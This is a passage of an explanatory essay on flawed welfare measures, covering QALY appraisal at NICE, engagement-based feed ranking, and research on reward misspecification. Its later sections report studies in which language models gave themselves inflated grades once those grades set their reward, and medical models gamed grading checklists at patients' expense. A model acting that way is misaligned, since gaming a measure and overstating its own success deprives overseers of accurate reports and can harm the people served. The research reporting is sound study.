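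However, the patient's weight cancels out of these steps, so the effect on the carer is always 0.123 minus the measured loss. If caring lowered the relative's quality of life by 0.20, the effect would be −0.077 and the patient's extra year would again count as a loss. The new method therefore makes the trap rarer without removing it. It also uses a figure from families in which both people were alive to estimate how much a death would reduce the survivor's quality of life. Finally, it reverses an unfairness that Mott and colleagues identified, in which the usual method counts a patient with a carer for less than one without. In the original example she would count for more, at the expense of patients who have no carer.

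### Scarcity and the committee's judgement

Scarcity gives defenders of the QALY a strong argument. Money spent on one drug isn't available for another, and a health service that refuses to compare them will still help some patients and not others, only less openly. Mott and colleagues warn that when a committee funds a treatment that would normally fail the test, other, unidentified patients lose health. This justifies ranking treatments by what they achieve for their cost, but it doesn't justify the result for Alice, whose new treatment cost no more than the old one.

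In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide what it covers. This prevents those decisions from giving disabled patients' lives less weight, but Medicare's budget is still limited.

NICE keeps the QALY but lets committees depart from it. They can multiply a treatment's QALY gain by 1.2 or 1.7 if the disease is severe enough. If the disease that Alice, Bob and Claire share qualified for the lower figure, the cost of treating all three would fall from £22,800 to £19,000 per QALY. The multiplier can't help Alice on her own, because her QALY gain is negative and would stay negative. Committees also seldom count carers' quality of life. NICE cites a review of its decisions up to 2022, which found that 4 percent of ordinary appraisals included it, compared with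 65 percent of those for very rare diseases.

NICE's decisions on nusinersen and risdiplam are good evidence that this discretion matters. NICE made both drugs available despite the calculations, under agreements to collect more data. Maximising QALYs alone would not have justified this.

Discretion works best when the perverse result is obvious. Schneider expects agencies to keep funding feeding tubes for severely disabled children whatever the QALY figures show, and worries more about cases where nobody notices the problem. A committee that sees only an average weight of 0.167 can't tell that one of the three patients has a negative weight, so that keeping that patient alive lowers the total. Mott and colleagues recommend that analysts show committees the results with and without carers, and suggest separating the components of the total. Reporting patients with negative weights separately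 would also let a committee see when a drug is failing its assessment because it keeps those patients alive.

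## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

When a QALY calculation gives a perverse result, a NICE committee can overrule it. Social media companies rank far too many posts for a committee to check, so a score usually determines what people see. That score is based mostly on engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time.

### How engagement ranking works

A typical system ranks a feed in four steps:

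1. It gathers recent posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions, such as liking the post or replying to it.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, then adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals, with the highest at the top.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 the system at Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting a post, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

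Suppose the system has two posts to rank for a user called Dana. In one, a friend writes that she is recovering well from an operation. In the other, a stranger insults everyone who votes the way Dana does. The weights and probabilities in this example are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's news: probability | Points | Stranger's insult: probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
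| Like | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 15 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Stay for two minutes | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | | 1.85 |

The feed ranks the insult first, although Dana is eight times as likely to like her friend's news. If she spends ten minutes arguing and goes to bed angry, she may wish she had never seen the insult, but the total subtracts nothing for that. Her reply may also move similar posts up her feed tomorrow, because the system learns from what she does.

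The order depends on the weights. If all three actions counted equally, the friend's news would rank first, 0.45 to 0.19. A company that gives replies a high weight assumes that a reply is a good sign, regardless of its content.

Platforms have sensible reasons to start from behaviour. They can record what everybody clicks, whereas few users answer surveys, and people generally spend time on things they like. Economists call the wants that people's behaviour suggests revealed preferences, and the wants people report when asked stated preferences. Platforms that rank by engagement use revealed preferences as a guide to what is good for users, but this guide fails in cases like Dana's argument with a stranger.

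### A platform that only wants to please

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a platform can produce a feed people regret using even if it aims only to make them happy, rather than to earn advertising money from their attention. This can happen because the platform observes users' behavior but can't directly observe whether they benefit. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

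In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two systems control a person's scrolling. System 1 is impulsive. If the current item appeals to it, the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If the item doesn't, system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to keep scrolling. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones.

While the person is still interested, each item is worth v on average to system 2. Viewing an item means giving up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she stays interested with probability q. An item appeals to system 1 with probability p, which the paper calls the content's "moreishness".

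A visit has two phases. The person is interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. She would then like to leave, but system 1 keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. This gives

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't visit at all. The table shows some results when v is 2 and W is 1.

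| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

In two of these rows she views ten items. One visit is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing, but the platform can't tell them apart by session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a benefit of zero. Beyond that level she quits abruptly, which would confuse a platform that had seen engagement rise until then.

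Moreish items are sometimes better items too. When they are, increasing a feed's moreishness can help users up to a point before it starts to hurt them.

The same arithmetic shows how a platform could improve its figures by changing who is counted. If we add a second user, who gets only 1.4 from each item, both people visit and view six items each when p is 0.5. When p rises to 0.8, the first person views nine items and the second stays away. A company that reports only average viewing per active user would record a success, because that average rises from six to nine, even though total viewing falls from twelve to nine and both people are worse off.

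The model is theoretical, so it establishes that rising engagement can hide falling benefit, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look at which items people choose instead of how long they stay. In their model, each item offers a person some enrichment, u, which is what she really wants from it, and some temptation, t, which is its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

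choice score = λu + (1 − λ)t

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower value means temptation has more influence. In the model, λ is assumed to be higher when people rate something afterwards than when they choose it, because rating involves more thought. Ratings are therefore a better guide to enrichment than clicks, though still imperfect.

If a platform recommends only what is most enriching, users may not watch it. One of the paper's authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* when Netflix still posted DVDs, and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

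The table gives an invented example with λ at 0.4. The person can watch whatever the platform recommends or switch to another app.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Drama | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Celebrity gossip | 3 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, she switches to the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends all three videos, she watches the gossip and gets 3. The best policy is to recommend the drama without the gossip, which gives her 6. But if her alternative were revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, its choice score would be 4.2. She would then choose any of the videos over revising, so the platform would help her most by recommending nothing.

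Anwar and colleagues think their model suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than it suits X or Facebook, where people have usually read a post before they can decide to skip it.

Both papers attribute the problem to the measure. On their view, a platform that could observe how much people benefit should maximise that benefit. Someone who thinks the focus on outcomes is the problem might still object to the drama example, because the platform hides the gossip from an adult who would have chosen it, without asking whether she wants that kind of help.

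### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its main feed, citing users' wellbeing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the teams building the feed would switch from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for us, while passive reading and watching may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

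Facebook then had to score how "meaningful" each interaction was. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal described the weights, using internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. An early version gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment, and 30 for a substantial comment, and adjusted these for how the people involved were connected. A substantial comment could therefore earn 30 points whether it congratulated a new parent or called someone a traitor.

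According to the same reporting, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people, and that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 percent. When staff proposed a correction to the formula, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it if it would significantly reduce the proxy, meaningful social interactions, according to an internal memo.

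Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. One of its vice-presidents said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to catch them. The first point is fair, and a party that has chosen to run negative posts has an interest in blaming an algorithm.

Facebook's treatment of the angry emoji is better evidence. The Washington Post reported that the company originally gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, and that its data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. When Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in 2020, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. This suggests that the weight did harm without increasing engagement.

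### What Twitter's algorithm chose

Most studies of angry posts can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the choices of users, who may follow angry people because they enjoy their posts. Milli and colleagues therefore compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten posts the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. The participants then answered questions about the posts from both feeds, shown in random order.

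The table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations (SD), which show how much the answers about the chronological feed varied. A positive number means the engagement feed scored higher.

| Question | Difference |
|---|---|
| How angry was the author? | +0.47 SD |
| How angry was the author? (political posts only) | +0.75 SD |
| Did the post express hostility to a political out-group? | +0.24 SD |
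| How angry did the post make you? | +0.27 SD |
| How happy did the post make you? | +0.12 SD |
| How do you now feel about your political opponents? | −0.17 SD |
| Do you want to see posts like this? | +0.06 SD |
| Do you want to see posts like this? (political posts only) | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts the algorithm chose, so engagement has some value as a proxy for what people want. But they liked the political posts it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that judged the algorithm by time alone would have thought it was serving them well.

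The engagement feed made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier. Hedonists can't easily call this a success or a failure without knowing whether the extra happiness outweighed the extra distress, and the engagement score measures neither.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They reordered the roughly twenty posts each person had seen, putting the ones that person wanted more of at the top. The new feed contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed and made readers happier. However, nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers saw fewer posts from their opponents.

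A small change, breaking ties between equally welcome posts in favour of the less hostile one, sharply reduced hostility without showing readers more posts from their own side than the other feeds did. A real platform also has far more than twenty posts to choose from, and could perhaps find civil posts from opponents that people would be glad to read. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured only one moment, so it can't show what years of such a feed would do.

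### Six months with other algorithms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms in people's ordinary feeds. The 9,386 participants, who used Facebook, X and Reddit, installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. Each person received either the platform's normal ranking or one of the alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Two of the algorithms promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion or careful reasoning, and one of those also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible outlets, promoted posts that challenged political stereotypes, or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

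| Outcome | Average effect of the five algorithms |
|---|---|
| Polarisation index | −0.027 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Wellbeing | No significant effect |
| Index of positive experiences on social media | −0.038 SD |

The polarisation index mainly reflects how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. On a 100-point scale, this gap shrank by about 1.5 points, equal to about two and a half years of the average increase in the United States. The effect on the index is small, and the index was one of ten main outcomes, so the result could be partly luck. However, an earlier experiment on X found a similar reduction of 2.1 points. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the effect might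 be larger if a platform made the same changes for everyone.

The increase in time on X suggests that a company can make its feed less divisive without losing its audience. It also suggests that X's usual algorithm did not maximize the time people spent there.

However, users reported slightly worse experiences with the new algorithms, mostly because of those that added news (−0.068 SD) or challenged stereotypes (−0.064 SD). Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that some of the added posts may have been unpleasant or may have displaced posts people valued. The algorithm that demoted insults did better, reducing polarisation by 0.042 SD without significantly affecting people's experiences.

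Reducing polarisation would be a poor objective by itself. Participants became warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, and both changes narrow the gap between their feelings towards the two parties. An optimiser designed only to close that gap could do so by making people dislike both parties equally.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A well-intentioned message added to a feed can also fail when the company leaves the ranking objective unchanged. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave higher ranking scores in a randomly chosen group's feeds to short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group was 14.75 percent higher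 than among other users, and overall use was 2.18 percent higher. The increase lasted for weeks after the videos stopped.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm had underestimated how much many users liked celebrity videos. It had rarely shown them any, so it had little data on whether they would watch. The campaign provided that data, and afterwards the algorithm recommended more of the same kind of content. Novelty could explain why people watched during the campaign, but it doesn't easily explain why the increase outlasted the videos.

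Luo and colleagues also describe this as the algorithm correcting a mistake about what people enjoy, and some users may have been better off. But the reminder to stop watching was meant to get people to sleep. Under the engagement objective, it was one more video, and people's responses to it were information about how to keep them watching.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

These studies support the claim that engagement ranking can promote posts that people don't want, but the evidence that it causes lasting political hatred is much weaker. Researchers working with Meta ran large experiments that gave people chronological feeds, removed reshared posts, showed less from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. According to a summary by Stray and colleagues, none of these changes affected polarisation. A 2026 experiment that switched people between X's algorithmic and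 chronological feeds didn't affect it either.

The null results have two limits. Everyone else on the platform kept the usual feed, so the experiments couldn't test whether ranking changes what politicians and journalists post, as the Polish party said it had. A chronological feed also isn't designed to reduce hostility. The experiment on X that produced the 2.1-point reduction demoted hostile political posts directly, and took only ten days.

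The evidence on wellbeing is also mixed. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. Yet the five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had no detectable effect on wellbeing over several months. The order of the posts may matter less than how long people spend reading them, or what they give up to do so.

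People also disagree about whether heavy use is an addiction. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual doesn't list social media addiction as a disorder. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, because formal models of addiction also include how past use changes a person's body and what she will later enjoy. But in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cites a Stanford psychiatrist who testified to "an explosion of people presenting with addiction" to digital media. The court also cites an internal Meta presentation from 2022, which reported behaviours associated with "problematic use" in 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week, and late-night use that probably displaced sleep in 7.4 percent.

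Those figures don't establish what caused the behaviour. The judge concluded that problematic use is one cause of a mental health crisis among young people in New Mexico, but also noted evidence that genes, families, poverty and violence affect their mental health. Statistics showing that depression rose during the same years as social media use can't separate these causes. Whether a doctor would call users addicted matters less for judging the objective than it does in court, because engagement is a misleading score for any evening of scrolling that people regret.

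The judgment describes a clearer and much more serious harm. It found that Meta's systems recommended children's accounts to adult predators, and predators' accounts to children, when they predicted that this would lead to engagement. According to an internal document from 2019, 26 percent of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. This could happen even if every prediction was accurate, since an adult who seeks out children's accounts is likely to engage with more of them. The score counted the adult's interest but not the child's safety, so the damage fell on something the objective left out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

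Courts and regulators acted on some of this evidence in 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury held Meta and Google responsible for damage to the mental health of a young woman who says her addiction to their platforms began in childhood. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In New Mexico, a jury found in March that Meta had violated consumer law 75,000 times and imposed penalties of $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 in the state to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. He did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, because Meta's competitors use them too and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage (ABC News, *New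 Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). Meta has said it will appeal. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) announces a provisional finding, which Meta can still contest, that the company broke the EU's Digital Services Act, and calls for a recommender system that is "less engagement-oriented". This goes further than New Mexico's time limit because it would change what the ranking system optimizes for.

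## How the strength of optimisation changes the result

Health services and governments have used flawed measures of welfare for decades, mostly without disaster. NICE's committees, for example, deliberated and then funded drugs even though the calculations had counted some babies' survival against the drugs. People who think a better measure is enough can cite this record as evidence that even a rough measure does limited damage. Critics can reply that nobody optimised those measures very hard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes doesn't settle the disagreement, because it describes where an optimiser ends up and not how hard it must optimise to get there.

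Testing the two explanations requires keeping the objective fixed and changing only the strength of optimisation. Researchers can do this with simulated patients, though a hospital can't do it with real ones.

### Larger agents with the same flawed goals

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher score. The score was a proxy for a "true" goal, which they measured separately and did not use in training. They repeated this with larger neural networks, assuming that these can usually find better strategies.

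One agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. It chose a dose every five minutes from the last four hours of readings. The proxy was the patient's health risk. The true goal was the expected cost of insulin and hospital visits, which may matter more to a patient who struggles to afford treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit. The agent's behaviour did not change suddenly in this case.

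Another agent set the level of social distancing for a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. The true goal balanced public health, the economy and political cost, and the proxy left out political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But they did so when people could see few signs of an epidemic, which Pan and colleagues thought might cause unrest. Here the true score fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

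The tests covered nine proxies, including some for traffic control and a video game. The true score fell in five cases, abruptly in four of them. The other four proxies were also flawed, including one that gave too little weight to health in the epidemic, but they did not lower the true score.

An abrupt fall is hard to predict, because the slightly weaker system shows no sign of it. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but each method they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

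Whether these results count as harm depends on the goal that Pan and colleagues called the true one. Many people would gladly pay more for safer insulin treatment, or accept early restrictions that keep hospitals empty. The experiments are evidence that stronger optimisation can sacrifice whatever a designer leaves out, but they are weaker evidence that the patients or citizens would have been worse off.

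### Why a good proxy stops working

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan used the same two simulators in *Correlated Proxies*. They use the term "base policy" for the baseline behaviour under which a proxy tracks the true goal, and define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true score lower than the base policy's. This is a stricter test than Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy, which requires only that some change of policy would raise the proxy score while lowering the true one.

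In the traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the slip roads, so that traffic already on the motorway could flow freely while everyone behind them waited. Human drivers almost never do this, so data on ordinary driving would not have revealed that speed was a bad guide there. A stronger optimiser is more likely to find such situations because they yield high scores that ordinary behaviour misses.

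In the glucose experiment, the proxy emphasised cost, while the true goal was to reduce health risk. Optimising the proxy made the health score more than eight times worse than the base policy's. In the epidemic experiment, where the proxy omitted political cost, the true score became more than twice as bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the resulting strategy as keeping a strict lockdown even when infection rates were low.

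The size of the proxy's rare errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often that gap is extremely large. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. A nurse might misjudge residents' distress by a point or two, but a falsified record can create an enormous error, and a search for the highest scores will tend to select it. A designer who knows only the average error therefore can't tell how dangerous further optimisation is.

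El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result assumes that the gap is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that when extreme values of both the goal and the gap are very rare, dependence between them does not change the kind of Goodhart effect.

### Language models that grade themselves

Self-grading gives an optimiser the easiest possible way to corrupt a measure. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in a sentence. They compared three arrangements:

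- An external check set the reward, and the model gave no grade.
- The model graded its own answer, but the external check still set the reward.
- The model graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward.

The last two used the same request for a grade and differed only in whether the model was trained to raise that grade. When the grade set the reward, one model learned to give itself high marks for summaries and stopped doing the task well. Its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the external score for its work was about 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, the external score was about 0.20.

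Grades for summaries exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The smaller gap may be ordinary overconfidence, or the external score may have been too low, since it measures overlap with a reference summary. In the other two tasks, where answers are clearly right or wrong, grades that didn't affect the reward were almost never inflated, and some were too low. The other model overstated its success when its grade set the reward, but it still got about three-quarters of the arithmetic right.

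This is good evidence that pursuing a measure can corrupt it, but the models were small and could cheat just by giving a high number. Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not stop more capable models from inflating their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

### Medical advice trained on checklists

Several studies in 2026 found similar problems in language models trained to answer medical questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used one model to grade another's answers against a checklist, and a panel of three stronger models to check the grader's decisions. When the grader was weak, the share of checklist items it newly credited but the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. Performance on a separate medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its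 gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising. Stopping training near step 200 would have produced a better model, even with the same flawed measure.

A stronger grader kept the rejected share between 15 and 21 percent, with no upward trend, but the checklist was still a problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answers for 86 percent of questions when it used the checklist, but preferred the original model's for 78 percent when it didn't. About 90 percent of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

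*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger fall. Training raised a model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its score for appropriateness, judged on criteria written by doctors, from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, including one against burying the advice to seek care. In a repeat of the training, most of the damage came within the first 50 of 300 steps, so light optimisation isn't always safe.

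This study has evidence for both sides. The model recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness when it was rewarded for a group of checklist items only if its answer satisfied all of them. This change left the checklist's wording intact, and its effect suggests that the measure partly caused the loss. Yet a model trained only to imitate example answers from the same collection scored 66.3 for appropriateness and also beat the reward-trained model on the checklist, though its score on a medical exam fell by almost six points.

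Other systems found different shortcuts. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every diagnosis, or gave answers vague enough to match many conditions. *medR* (2026) concerns treatment strategies learned from hospital records. Agents given extra reward for keeping patients stable learned to hold them in a safe condition without moving them towards discharge. Marklund and colleagues' imaginary therapist, who never lets a patient finish treatment, has the same incentive. *medR* removes this incentive for its agents by rewarding improvement instead of stability.

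AI models did the judging in the two checklist studies, and the hospital agents never treated anyone, so the appropriateness scores do not measure how many patients were harmed.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

If hard pursuit is part of the danger, designers can limit it without repairing the objective. *Correlated Proxies* subtracts a penalty that grows as a system moves away from the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true goal under the base policy. Let G be the system's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations, and D its distance from the base policy, which is large if it often reaches situations that used to be rare. Then

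true gain ≥ (G − D√(1 − r²)) / r

If r is 0.8, the square root is 0.6. A system that gains 2 on the proxy at a distance of 2.5 is guaranteed a true gain of at least (2 − 1.5)/0.8, or about 0.6. If it raises the proxy gain to 2.5 but moves to a distance of 5, the bound falls to about −0.6. The true score may still have risen, but the bound no longer guarantees it. The bound also requires that the system reach only situations that the base policy sometimes reaches.

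A system that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Measuring distance from the base policy by the situations a system reaches, rather than by its actions, detects this. The table gives the median true score from five training runs for the best version of each method. Scores closer to zero are better.

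| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy with no limit | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, staying close in actions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy, staying close in situations | −47.6 | −10.24 |
| True goal | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In the glucose task, staying close in situations achieved 86 percent of the improvement that training on the true goal produced, but in the epidemic task it achieved only 21 percent. The result was even worse in the medical checklist study, where a penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness worked only because the model stopped learning.

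These results are also somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the true score, which a real designer wouldn't have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* makes this objection and instead trains agents to do well under the least favourable true goal that fits the assumed correlation. This improved worst-case scores, but the designer still has to guess the correlation, and the paper identifies no principled way to choose it.

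### Choosing at random from the best options

Quantilising is another way to limit how strongly an agent optimises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises Jessica Taylor's proposal. An agent takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might choose, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q. That limit is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01.

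Suppose a care home's managers might propose any of 1,000 plans to reduce reported distress, each equally likely. One plan, which secretly sedates the residents, scores highest but brings no benefit and does 200 points of harm. The other plans are harmless, and the best of them brings 14 points of benefit. The other figures in this invented example are averages.

| Method | Plans it picks from | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result |
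|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the managers (q = 1) | 1,000 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Quantilise, q = 0.1 | 100 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Quantilise, q = 0.01 | 10 | 11 | 20 | −9 |
| Maximise the score | 1 | 0 | 200 | −200 |

At q = 0.1 the home does better than its managers, but gets less than half the benefit of the best honest plan. The shortfall would be similar if the measure were perfect. Without the sedation plan, maximising would bring 14 points and quantilising about 8.

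At q = 0.01 the average score is higher still, but residents are worse off. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Repeated choices add to the risk. A home that chooses afresh every week at q = 0.1 has a 41 percent chance of picking the sedation plan at least once in a year, compared with 5 percent if it copies its managers.

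The method also depends on the trusted distribution being safe. Some American nursing homes already drugged residents to keep them quiet. If 5 percent of the plans in the distribution involved sedation and all of them scored in the top 10 percent, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would choose sedation half the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilisation's safety guarantee needs a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action's true value, and that without one, only imitation is safe. In three simple games, Carey's quantilisers beat agents that maximised a flawed score, but they clearly beat imitation in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two.

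### From simulated patients to institutions

These experiments weaken the case for trusting outcome-only welfare objectives because they have done limited damage for decades. They show that the same flawed objective can be harmless when pursued weakly and harmful when pursued strongly, so a good record at one level of effort is poor evidence of safety at a higher one. They can't show how close any health service or government is to the point where harm begins, because they measure effort by the size of a neural network, which can't be done for a ministry.

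Researchers know the true score in a simulation only because they defined it. Cost and health swapped roles as proxy and true goal between the glucose studies. A real health service has to consider both, and no simulation can determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

Simulators also leave out much of what people in an institution do. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that models of hospital operations may omit how the organisation responds, and that clinicians may change, delay or ignore a system's recommendations. A nurse who refuses to sedate a resident limits optimisation in a way that none of these penalties represents. But staff can also make matters worse, as they did by adding false diagnoses to residents' records. A real institution could therefore be safer or more dangerous than its simulation.

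Institutions can pursue a bad measure without AI. Zhao gives the example of length of stay, which can reward a hospital for sending patients home too soon. A trained system may find such shortcuts faster, and without the reluctance of a doctor who has to face the patient. Zhao recommends running a system silently alongside staff, then testing it in controlled trials, and continuing to monitor it afterwards, because staff and patients may change their behaviour once it is in use.

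## Objectives built on people's preferences

The victims of many of the degenerate solutions described so far would have refused them. Care home residents don't want staff to sedate them for making noise, and most people who consider Nozick's machine would rather stay out. An obvious remedy is to make people's own wishes the target, so that an optimiser loses points for drugging a resident who wants to stay awake. Like a consent requirement, such an objective can protect things its designers never thought to list.

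A resident's preferences can also cover how other people treat her. If she objects to staff hiding drugs in her food, the deception frustrates her wishes even if she never discovers it. People can want different things, so one resident could choose a life of engineered pleasure while her neighbour refuses it. On a desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, an objective built on preferences targets welfare itself rather than a proxy for it, because getting what she wants is what makes a resident's life go well.

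### Which preferences to satisfy

People often say they want one thing and choose another. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When they designed a feed for an imaginary user, they considered it better and more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. Kim and colleagues excluded people who showed no gap between stated and revealed preferences, so we can't estimate from this study how common the gap is.

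A third option is to satisfy informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if she knew more or thought harder. This helps when a resident asks for a drug without knowing its side effects. But nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so a system has to infer it from what people do and say, using some theory of how they make mistakes.

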